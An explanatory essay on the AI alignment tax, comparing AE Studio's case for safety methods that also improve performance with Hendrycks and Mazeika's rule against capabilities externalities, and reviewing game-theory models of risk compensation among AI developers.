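# Whether lowering the alignment tax favours safety over capabilities

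## The alignment tax and what it means to favour safety

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it acts as the people who build and use it intend. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what developers give up by building such a system instead of an unaligned one. On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, the term covers developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as the competence or intelligence he gives up if he insists on an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants.

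Developers are more likely to use a safety method when the alignment tax is low, so research that lowers the tax may improve safety. It may also speed up capabilities, because an aligned system that costs less or works better is a better product, and the revenue and investment it attracts can pay for more powerful systems sooner. People who work on AI safety disagree about which effect is larger.

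### What the tax consists of

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a drop in the model's performance on some task. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time and pay for the people who supply feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

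Leike gives rough estimates for the last two. He guesses that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the language model it was built on. Most of that effort would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. In practice, he adds, a larger model probably gets more alignment work because its higher development cost justifies a bigger team. The work took about nine months the first time, but by the time Leike wrote, his team could do it within three by reusing data and code.

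He also suggests a way to turn the performance tax into money. Suppose that an aligned model does worse than the unaligned one, but regains the old standard if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. Each question then takes twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. If only a tenth of tasks need help, and those need four answers each, the three extra answers come to a tax of 30%. (Leike's own figure is 40%, because he counts the first answer too.)

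Experimental papers mostly use a narrower measure, the change in a test score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. A model that scores 70 before and 66 after has a tax of 4 points. *SAVeR²* (2026) makes the same comparison for reasoning tests alone, but counts any score at or above the old one as no tax. So the first formula can give a negative number and the second cannot.

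*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause. The evidence it cites includes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples and found that the set that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. That comparison is too little to show that a loss is inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, treats the trade-off as dependent on how developers train and test their models, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

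LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

But a tax can become prohibitive long before it reaches the maximum. Leike thinks that even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, where customers can easily move to a rival. He would accept a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times for AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory, depending on how much work they must do, because those systems don't have to compete for customers.

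The alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that an alignment method leaves a system more capable or useful than it would otherwise be. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. Kornai and colleagues use the term "safety dividend" in a 2023 paper quoted by Wiktionary. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, raises the possibility of a negative tax in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, challenging LessWrong's claim that No Tax is the best case. A negative tax isn't necessarily good for safety, since the extra capability may itself be dangerous.

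### Paying the tax and reducing it

Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to bear it. The EA Forum's summary of his view mentions persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate. A comment under Christiano's post on the talk, *ai alignment landscape*, also includes part of AI policy work in this approach, because better coordination makes developers more able to bear the tax.

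The other way is to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance the kinds of AI that are easier to align, or make the kinds that developers already use easier to align. Either way, the aim is to reduce the tax to a level developers will accept.

Tax-reduction research belongs to this second approach. OpenAI did some of it while building InstructGPT, whose first version did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. A more recent example is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data. The paper recommends the method partly on the ground that it needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

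There is also a case for doing such work early. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) expect future developers to weigh costs against benefits when choosing safety features, so researchers can influence those choices now by making the features cheaper. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding safety features near the end costs more and is sometimes not feasible.

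Accepting the alignment tax and lowering it affect the pace of AI differently. A developer that accepts the tax gives up performance, money or time, so its systems arrive no sooner and perhaps later. Lowering the tax lets the developer keep those resources, which it can then use to improve capability.

Cutting the alignment tax from 10% to zero does not increase the maximum capability of AI, because the developer could always have built the unaligned system. The cut can speed up capabilities progress only indirectly, for instance if a company releases a product it would otherwise have held back. If the tax is negative, the alignment method directly increases the maximum capability.

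### How RLHF works

Much of the argument is about one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The starting point is a pretrained language model. Such a model has learned to continue a piece of text, and if a user types a question it may well continue with more questions. Leike lists the steps that developers of early chatbots took from there:

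1. The developers collect prompts, and people write good answers to them. These answers are the demonstrations, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people judge which is better.
3. The developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a given answer.
4. The developers train the first model further. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
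5. People evaluate the result, and the developers go back and fix what went wrong.

People could not rate every answer that the model writes in the fourth step, so the reward model stands in for them.

This procedure leaves open what the raters should reward. Developers usually want both helpfulness, which means doing what the user asks, and harmlessness, which means declining to do harm. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, while one that grants every request will also help users who want to hurt somebody. Training can move a model towards one target and away from the other.

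This is why a single figure for the tax of RLHF can mislead. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. By that measure the tax was heavily negative. But Leike points out that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, and refusing legitimate requests is itself a performance tax. The gain comes from training the model to be helpful, whereas any loss would come from training it to be harmless.

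The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Almost any RLHF-trained assistant looks like an improvement over a raw pretrained model. But a company with no interest in safety would still train its model to be helpful, because customers want that. The unaligned alternative on the market is therefore more like a model trained only for helpfulness, and a negative tax is much harder to show against that baseline.

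### When research favours safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea that some research deserves priority because it affects the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably cannot be prevented, because no ban is fully effective. People can, however, influence how fast technologies develop and, potentially, in which order. He therefore proposed differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he would promote vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be roughly neutral for security.

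A later working paper, *Differential technology development*, turns the idea into a general principle for governments and others, using low-emission energy as its precedent. Christiano applies the idea to AI in *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he wanted to fund, by asking for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general.

A single piece of research often improves both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an unwanted gain in general AI ability that comes as a side effect of safety research. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more honest, or by improving its calibration, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. But a model also becomes more truthful if it knows more, which is a gain in general capability. Human feedback is another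 example. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences can amount to making it smarter.

They propose that safety researchers report both effects and try to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and that more cautious researchers aim for no capabilities externality at all. Such ratios are useful for comparing methods in a laboratory, but they do not show whether a method lowers total risk. The harm from a capabilities externality depends largely on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive, which a ratio of two test scores does not measure.

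A fuller test has to include time. Research favours safety if the risk it removes at a given level of capability is greater than the risk it adds by bringing that capability sooner. Both are measured against what would have happened without the research.

Earlier arrival adds risk mainly because safety researchers have less time to prepare, but it can also remove some risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), models an AI laboratory with two kinds of hazard. One builds up with every month the laboratory spends at a given level of capability, and the other comes with each step up in capability, regardless of speed. Slower development lowers both hazards by giving safety knowledge time to grow, but it also prolongs exposure to the first.

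*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a case in which longer exposure to risk outweighs the benefit of keeping the hazard low. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's standard assumption, a rule that slows development to keep the hazard under a ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, although the comparison depends on how the model sets up its hazards. Bostrom had a different reason for thinking, in 2002, that early superintelligence was desirable. He argued that it would help with other threats and that its own dangers had to be faced eventually. On this view, faster development is less of a concern.

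The simplest case is safety research that doesn't speed up capabilities. In one of Gan's scenarios, the extra computing power for safety is taken from what customers would have used, and capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is a judgement fed into the model, so the result illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. Research that lowers the alignment tax seldom leaves the timing of capabilities unchanged.

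Some made-up figures show how the test works in the harder cases. Suppose a training method lowers the chance of catastrophe at a given level of capability by 4 percentage points but brings that level six months sooner, and each month of lost preparation adds half a point. The method removes 4 points of risk and adds 3, so it passes. It would fail if the safety gain were only 2 points, or if the speed-up were ten months, which would add 5 points. If competitors would have produced four of the six months of speed-up anyway, the research is responsible for only the other two, which add 1 point, so it passes by a wider margin. But if companies would have made the same safety improvement on their own to satisfy customers, the research isn't responsible for the 4-point reduction.

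## The arguments for and against safety methods that also improve performance

Companies already make some safety improvements because customers want them. AE Studio, the company that raised the possibility of a negative alignment tax, thinks researchers should build on this by looking for safety methods that also make AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead advise safety researchers to try not to raise general capability at all.

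### AE Studio's argument

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio reasons roughly as follows:

1. Companies will keep building more powerful AI, because there is too much money at stake for anyone to stop them.
2. They adopt methods that make their systems perform better, since otherwise they lose ground to rivals.
3. Some methods, including ones that nobody has discovered yet, make a system both safer and more capable.
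4. Companies will therefore adopt those methods out of self-interest, even if they care nothing about safety and have no agreement with each other.

AE Studio concludes that researchers should look for safety methods that also improve performance. It would probably prefer them even to methods that make a system safer without any alignment tax. A company has no reason to refuse a method with zero tax, but it has no reason to switch to it either, and a performance gain (a negative tax) would give it one. The best case AE Studio can imagine is a method that removes all existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) and improves performance so much that nobody could compete without it.

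Developers would still face a trade-off between safety and performance if the alignment tax were negative. AE Studio describes the aim as moving the whole safety–usefulness frontier, which is the best safety a developer can get at each level of usefulness with its current methods. A developer with a better frontier can have more of both, or it can use the whole improvement to increase usefulness and leave safety where it was.

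The post's main example is RLHF. AE Studio admits that it is an imperfect alignment method that probably won't work on much more advanced systems. But the leading laboratories all use it, and AE Studio thinks they do so because competition requires it, and probably not because they worry about catastrophe. Their use of RLHF is good evidence for the second step of the argument but weaker evidence for the third, because they may want RLHF only for the helpfulness it produces.

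AE Studio is more excited about designs that nobody has yet made to work at scale. It suggests building other people's interests into an AI system's own goals, so that the system considers them in every decision. People would rather work with an AI they can trust, so such a system might be more useful as well as safer. AE Studio prefers this to adding oversight and controls to a system whose aims are uncertain. It calls the idea of a negative tax speculative and does not think companies should push ahead with capabilities before robust methods of this kind exist.

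AE Studio has a stake in the argument because it does the kind of alignment research it recommends. In early 2025 it made its case to American policymakers in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. It asked for government support for neglected alignment research and proposed grants, computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that adopt good alignment methods. It also suggested that data centres on federal land reserve some computing power for alignment research that doesn't hold back capability.

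AE Studio's essay lists ten papers as examples of alignment improving performance, and the list shows how loosely people can use the word "alignment". One paper has a model generate, combine and refine candidate answers to do better on planning tasks. AE Studio counts this as aligning the model's reasoning process, but a company interested only in capability would do the same thing. Another paper averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which preserves most of the original abilities and so keeps the alignment tax small, though still positive. AE Studio itself warns against safetywashing, which means presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety, so its argument needs examples that clearly do more than improve general capability.

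### Whether developers can keep the useful part and drop the safe part

One commenter on the post doubted that a whole technique can have a negative tax. The commenter gave the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent check whether the action is ethical, whether it will work, what it will cost, or all of these. Checking makes the agent more capable. But a developer who leaves out the ethical check keeps that gain and saves a little time, so the ethical check still carries a small positive tax.

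The commenter thought the same was true of RLHF. If a company told its raters to reward only helpful answers and ignore harmlessness, the model would probably lose no capability and might gain some.

AE Studio agreed that developers can use some techniques, including the checking step, for either alignment or capability. But it replied that other techniques improve both, because the gain in capability is part of how they work, and gave RLHF as the best example. It also thought the commenter overemphasised refusals, since RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, and that difference goes far beyond refusing to answer.

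That reply doesn't answer the objection. Much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model is helpfulness, which a company with no interest in safety would also train for. RLHF works the same way whatever the raters reward, so a developer can use the same method to train for a different target. RLHF looks more like the checking step under AE Studio's own distinction.

The same problem affects AE Studio's comparison, in the essay for policymakers, of alignment to the F-16 fighter. The F-16's designers insisted on a light and agile aircraft when military leaders preferred heavy ones. Air forces around the world later bought it because it performed better, whether or not they shared the designers' theory. But the F-16's agility depended on its lightness, whereas an AI developer can often remove harmlessness training and keep the model helpful.

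Building other people's interests into a system's goals might be harder to undo if the system needs those goals to cooperate well. A developer may still be able to separate the goals from the ability to cooperate, because a system can predict what people want without having the goal of helping them get it, as a competent fraudster does.

Still, a company may not bother to separate the safe part from the useful part. The commenter pointed out that raters who aren't told what to reward will probably favour answers that are both helpful and decent. Removing the decency would then take extra work, so the safer model could be easier to produce. A method can therefore spread some safety by default even when a determined developer could remove it, though this protects against careless companies much better than against malicious ones.

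### What else the money could buy

Another commenter argued that spending on alignment should be compared with the best alternative use of the money. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on an alignment method and its model's score rises by 3 points. The alignment tax is negative compared with doing nothing. But if spending the same $10 million on ordinary capability research would have raised the score by 5 points, the laboratory has given up 2 points by choosing alignment.

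AE Studio thought this risked becoming a dispute about definitions. It granted the point for the sake of argument and answered that some alignment methods might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. This is much stronger than the claim that a method improves performance, and the post doesn't show that any method meets this standard. The stronger claim isn't always needed, because a company that can afford both an alignment project and a capabilities project will fund both if each brings in more than it costs. The objection matters most when the projects compete for something scarce, such as computing power or skilled researchers.

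A negative alignment tax also matters less if companies can tolerate a small loss in performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* assumes strong competition, and Leike's guess that even a 10% tax might be too much rests on a similar assumption. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) questions this assumption, pointing out that small taxes are intolerable only in an efficient market. It predicts that the early market for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) will be extremely inefficient. In such a market, a company might keep a safety method that lowers performance by 2 points. Researchers would then have less need for methods with a negative tax, because those with a small positive tax would spread too.

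Costs can also fall with time. In its essay for policymakers, AE Studio cites precision-guided weapons, which military research turned from million-dollar prototypes into affordable components. This example supports spending on alignment early to reduce a positive alignment tax, whether or not alignment makes anything more capable.

### Whether an agent bound to others' goals must do worse

A third, more abstract objection is that alignment must reduce performance "in the limit", meaning for agents so advanced that they pursue a single consistent goal. The commenter who raised it argued that an agent pursuing goal A will be worse at achieving A if it must also serve B.

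In one form, this is a mathematical fact. Let X be the set of things the agent could do, A(x) how far an action x achieves the agent's own goal, and B(x) how far it achieves other people's goals. If the agent must keep B at or above some level b, then

$$\max_{x \in X,\; B(x) \ge b} A(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} A(x)$$

The left side is the best the agent can do for itself under the restriction, and the right side is the best it can do without it. The free agent can choose anything the restricted agent can, so the restriction can never help the agent.

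Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, answered this objection in September 2024. He said developers should build the agent so that its own goals include the goals of others, which would leave it with no separate aim to sacrifice. He suspected that such a design could even have a negative alignment tax, because many other social skills may depend on it.

His answer removes the conflict inside the agent, but an agent that wants both A and B still can't achieve more of A than one that wants only A and pursues it perfectly.

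However, little about the alignment tax follows from the inequality. The tax is what developers lose, and they care how well an AI achieves their goals, not its own. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly may be worth nothing to them. The inequality also depends on the agent always finding the best option, but training may fail to find it. A restriction that steers training away from bad solutions can therefore improve the result.

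Even a perfect agent loses nothing from a restriction if its best unrestricted option already meets it. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* gives a case where this is nearly true. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI kills everyone because it calculates that it can then fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No company today would pay for an AI that plans that far ahead, so limiting how far ahead an AI plans reduces its commercial value very little.

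Other restrictions benefit the wider public but cost the developer money, because the harmful behaviour is profitable. A company may earn more from an assistant that keeps lonely users talking for hours, or from one that helps with any request. A negative alignment tax is most plausible for faults that hurt both the developer and the public, and least plausible where the developer gains from the harm.

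### Three things called the tax

A method can make today's models safer and more useful without making dangerous AI less likely. One commenter argued that RLHF does this because it trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which hides the failures that remain. The commenter also argued that RLHF makes AI more valuable, which encourages companies to produce more of it. AE Studio replied that the fair comparison is with a world in which companies push ahead anyway without such a method, and that without this kind of training, leading models would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked.

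Another commenter identified a confusion behind such exchanges. People use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities:

- **The gap between the nearest systems.** This is how much harder it is to build the safe transformative AI closest to current technology than the closest dangerous one. (Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.)
- **The expected gap.** This compares the systems that people are likely to build. It is the expected difficulty of transformative AI given that it is safe, minus the expected difficulty of transformative AI whether it is safe or not.
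- **The average drag.** This is how much the effort spent on alignment reduces the usefulness of AI in general.

The average drag can be negative while both gaps remain positive. Suppose the nearest dangerous system is 10 years of work away and the nearest safe one is 13, a gap of 3 years. Suppose four-fifths of the systems people might plausibly build are dangerous and take 11 years on average, while the rest are safe and average 16. The overall average is then 12 years, which is 4 years less than the average for safe systems, so the expected gap is 4 years.

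Now suppose a safety team invents a training method that makes models more useful and brings every system, safe or dangerous, a year closer. The average drag of safety work is negative, because the team has sped up AI development. The gaps between safe and dangerous systems are unchanged. The nearest dangerous system is now 9 years away and the nearest safe one 12, so the dangerous one still comes first.

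The outcome would be different if the method brought safe systems four years closer without speeding up dangerous ones. The nearest safe system would then be 9 years away and the nearest dangerous one 10.

The commenter therefore thought that AE Studio was far too quick to call a negative average drag a hopeful sign. AE Studio agreed that a negative drag doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It said it wanted methods so closely tied to safety that companies would move towards them and away from other ways of getting the same capability. That is a reasonable goal, but a higher benchmark score after alignment training is evidence only about the average drag. To show that the gap between safe and unsafe AI has narrowed, researchers would also have to show that the method helps safe systems more than dangerous ones, which it may not do if developers can drop the safe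 part and keep the rest.

### The rule against capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve its score on a safety test. Models B and C both score better on the test, but only model C is also more capable than model A in general. By AE Studio's argument, model C is more promising because companies will want it. Hendrycks and Mazeika think model B more clearly improves safety.

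They argue that intelligence can help or harm safety, since a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage, on its own or in the hands of a malicious user. People, similarly, can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. So nobody can tell from model C's scores alone whether it is safer overall.

The other reason is that some safety scores rise with capability anyway. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image-recognition models, the more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better. A method that raises both may therefore bring only the improvement that ordinary progress would have produced, leaving the model no safer than others of the same accuracy. They also show that researchers can improve anomaly detection without substantially raising accuracy.

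This is why they want researchers to report how a method changes general capability as well as safety. They suggest measuring general capability with scores such as accuracy at recognising images or performance in video games. The strict version of their rule allows no gain in general capability.

That would exclude a good deal of work that people do in the name of safety:

- training models on people's ratings of summaries, answers and computer code, which covers most of RLHF as companies practise it;
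- making models more truthful by giving them more knowledge;
- improving an agent's understanding of the world so that its actions have fewer unintended consequences;
- training agents to plan further ahead so that they avoid irreversible actions;
- building more capable models in order to study the safety problems they will have.

Researchers could still work on honesty, calibration and anomaly detection. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about lasting human values, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, rather than users' preferences about tasks.

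The rule doesn't exclude all research that lowers the alignment tax, since a safety feature with a lower tax still doesn't make a model more capable than it would be without the feature. The rule conflicts with AE Studio's strategy only when the tax falls below zero.

One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can use the results later. Some companies argue that they should race to build powerful AI first because they have the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and even if someone could, they would not assume that racing reduces risk more than putting the same resources into safety.

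*Safety and general capabilities*, in Hendrycks's textbook the AI Safety Book, gives looser advice, telling researchers to pay attention to capabilities externalities and to speed up safety relative to capability. This allows a method that advances capabilities somewhat if the safety gain is large enough. Many alignment researchers seem to favour something like this, since most of those AE Studio surveyed rejected a ban on work that might advance capabilities.

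### What the strict rule gives up

The strict rule can make researchers choose the less useful project. Suppose one method lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and doesn't speed up AI. A second method lowers it by 6 points but brings dangerous capabilities forward by two months, and each month of lost preparation adds half a point. The second method lowers the risk by 5 points overall, but the strict rule still favours the first.

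This is the strongest objection to the rule, because such cases may be common. Many safety problems that researchers can study today are also commercial problems. A model that confidently makes things up, ignores instructions or fails in unusual conditions is both less safe and harder to sell. Researchers who refuse to make AI more useful would have to leave many of these faults unfixed. Their refusal would delay progress only slightly if, as seems likely, most of it comes from the much larger number of people who work on capabilities directly. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defends that work on similar grounds.

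Research can also pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test and still speed up AI, which the test is meant to prevent. An honest model may score no higher on tests of general ability but still win more customers, whose payments help fund the next model.

The main argument for a strict rule against any gain in general capability is that it is harder to bend than a judgement about overall effects, because researchers can measure benchmark scores. Nobody can measure how many months a paper delays or hastens the arrival of dangerous AI, so someone who wants to do exciting work at a leading company will find it easy to believe that the safety gain is large and the speed-up small. The strict rule is therefore a sensible default when the safety benefit is modest or uncertain, since even a small speed-up could then outweigh the benefit. When there is good evidence of a large safety benefit, following the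 rule means giving up too much safety.

### Where the two sides disagree

AE Studio's advice differs from that of Hendrycks and Mazeika, but both groups want research that helps safety more than capability, and both want to lower the alignment tax. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves, and AE Studio says that a capability gain with no real alignment benefit is not worth celebrating.

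The two sides disagree mainly about how many companies would adopt a safety method that doesn't improve performance. Suppose the method in the earlier example, which removes 4 points of risk but adds 3 by bringing dangerous capabilities six months sooner, is the kind AE Studio wants, so every company adopts it. Risk then falls by 1 point overall. A method that satisfies the strict rule would also remove 4 points if every company adopted it, and it would add none back because it causes no speed-up. But if only a quarter of the industry adopted it, and the benefit fell in proportion, it would also remove just 1 point. It would do even less if a single careless company could cause the catastrophe, because partial adoption would then protect very little.

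The size of the speed-up matters as much as the adoption rate. If competitors would have found four of those six months of progress anyway, the method AE Studio wants adds only 1 point of risk and has a net benefit of 3 points. Three-quarters of the industry would then have to adopt the method that satisfies the strict rule for it to do as well. AE Studio's position is strongest if companies ignore safety methods that don't improve performance and capabilities advance at much the same pace whatever safety researchers do. Hendrycks and Mazeika have the stronger case if companies will adopt safety methods that leave performance unchanged, or if safety researchers are responsible for much of the speed-up.

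## Game-theory models of what developers do when safety gets cheaper

A safety method that should reduce risk by 4 points may reduce it by less once companies adopt it, because a company with safer technology may take more risks with it. Researchers study this response with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

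In these game-theory models, a company that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure. In several of the models, developers use some or all of a safety improvement to build more powerful systems, and total risk can rise. In a more recent model, faster safety progress makes it easier for rivals to hold back.

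### Risk compensation and the performance boundary

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a driver who wears a seatbelt may drive faster. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, the extra risk usually cancels only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, expects a stronger effect in AI because companies will take extra risks to beat their rivals. The effect is also stronger when outsiders bear much of the harm and no regulator limits the risk.

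The group made a web app from the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out in a 2022 working paper. The app introduces the model with a puzzle. In it, researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government about it. Why are the systems that companies deploy a few years later just as risky as before?

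In the model, each company chooses a point on a frontier between safety and performance, much like the one AE Studio hopes to move. The breakthrough improves the whole frontier, but competition pushes companies to use the improvement to raise performance while leaving risk at its old level.

A made-up example, with a single firm and no rivals, shows how a firm can use up the whole improvement. Let p be the performance the firm chooses and kp the chance of disaster, so that k is the risk that comes with each unit of performance. The firm earns p if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster. On average it earns

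$$p(1 - kp)$$

This is highest at p = 1/(2k), where the chance of disaster, kp, is 50% whatever k is. If researchers halve k from 0.1 to 0.05, the firm doubles its performance from 5 to 10, and the risk stays at 50%.

The result changes if the firm cannot go beyond some level of performance, which Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. This table shows what the firm does with and without a ceiling of 6:

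| k | Performance, no ceiling | Risk, no ceiling | Performance, ceiling of 6 | Risk, ceiling of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.083 | 6 | 50% | 6 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 50% | 6 | 30% |
| 0.025 | 20 | 50% | 6 | 15% |

With the ceiling, the firm still uses the first part of the improvement to increase performance. Once it reaches the ceiling, it can't trade extra safety for more performance, so every further improvement lowers the risk. In the web app, total safety likewise starts to rise only when the alignment tax has fallen far enough for companies to reach the boundary.

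Modeling Cooperation concludes from this that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are probably already at the boundary. Somewhat cautious companies have held back on performance, so they can respond to a small safety improvement by increasing it. Only the largest improvements are certain to make these cautious companies safer.

The example can show this too. Suppose a disaster costs the firm 5 as well as its earnings. With k at 0.1, the firm chooses a performance of 2.5, and the risk is 25%. If k is halved, the firm would prefer a performance of 7.5, but the ceiling limits it to 6. The risk there is 30%, which is higher than before the improvement. Halving k again lowers the risk to 15%.

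Total risk can also rise in Trager et al.'s model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. Risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. The example has no competition, but it assumes that the improvement works at every level. If the improvement worked only up to a performance of 5, the cautious firm would stop at 5 and its risk would stay at 25%.

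Many real safety methods probably stop working at some level of capability, as AE Studio expects of RLHF. But this limit protects people only if developers notice it, because a company that wrongly believes its method still works will take more risk than it meant to.

The model leaves out the possibility that safety research may itself move the performance boundary, which matters a great deal for a negative alignment tax. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary. In the example, if the method that halves k from 0.1 to 0.05 also raises the performance ceiling from 6 to 8, the firm with no extra disaster cost ends up with a risk of 40% instead of 30%. That is still below the original 50%, but each unit added to the ceiling raises the risk by 5 percentage points, so a ceiling of 10 would cancel the safety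 gain.

### Safer technology in a race between countries

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each country's knowledge starts low and has some chance of rising in every period. A country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is completely safe, so a country has a reason to wait if it can do so without too much risk of losing the race.

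Winning is worth 0 to a country, a disaster is worth −1, and losing to the rival is worth −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two countries. If e is close to 1, losing is almost as bad as a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples e is 0.3 and one country starts ahead. What the countries do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time somebody deploys it:

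- If this risk is above about 20%, both can wait in equilibrium. If the country behind catches up, both deploy the weaker version.
- If it is between about 17% and 20%, the country behind waits, but both deploy the most powerful version once they are level.
- If it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Suppose safety researchers cut this risk from 25% to 15%. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Cutting the risk again, to 5%, lowers the chance of disaster to about 5%, still slightly worse than at the start.

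The comparison assumes that the two countries settle on the safest equilibrium available, which favours the period before the research. If they would have deployed their most powerful versions even without it, the research simply makes those versions safer.

This is also why the effect of safety research depends on how hostile the rivals are. Bitter rivals are already willing to deploy their most dangerous technology, so even modest safety research helps. Less hostile rivals have been holding that technology back, and a modest improvement in safety may tempt them to deploy it. Even so, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in the model, and often raises it.

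Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they would substantially reduce the danger. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided deploying for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to deploy even though large risks remain. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version safer, to encourage countries to use that one instead.

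The advice to wait is hard to follow because nobody knows where the real thresholds are. A research team that holds back a result could leave a rival's technology more dangerous than necessary. Making weaker systems safer avoids this problem, and the idea applies to companies as well as countries.

### Deploying once the risk looks acceptable

An informal argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a race between developers. A developer deploys a system when it thinks the risk is below some threshold. That threshold is likely to be too high for the public, because the developer receives much of the profit but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Safety research that brings the risk below the threshold can therefore lead to a deployment that is still far too dangerous.

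For example, a developer that accepts up to a 10% chance of catastrophe will not deploy a system with a 15% chance. If safety research lowers the chance to 8%, the developer will deploy the system, which raises the public's risk from zero to 8%, assuming the system could do no harm in the laboratory. If the chance had started at 9%, the developer would have deployed the system without the research, and the same 7-point improvement would have cut the public's risk to 2%.

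*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses aircraft to show that an unsafe technology can be harmless if everyone can see that it is unsafe. If nobody could build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't constantly die in crashes, because they wouldn't fly.

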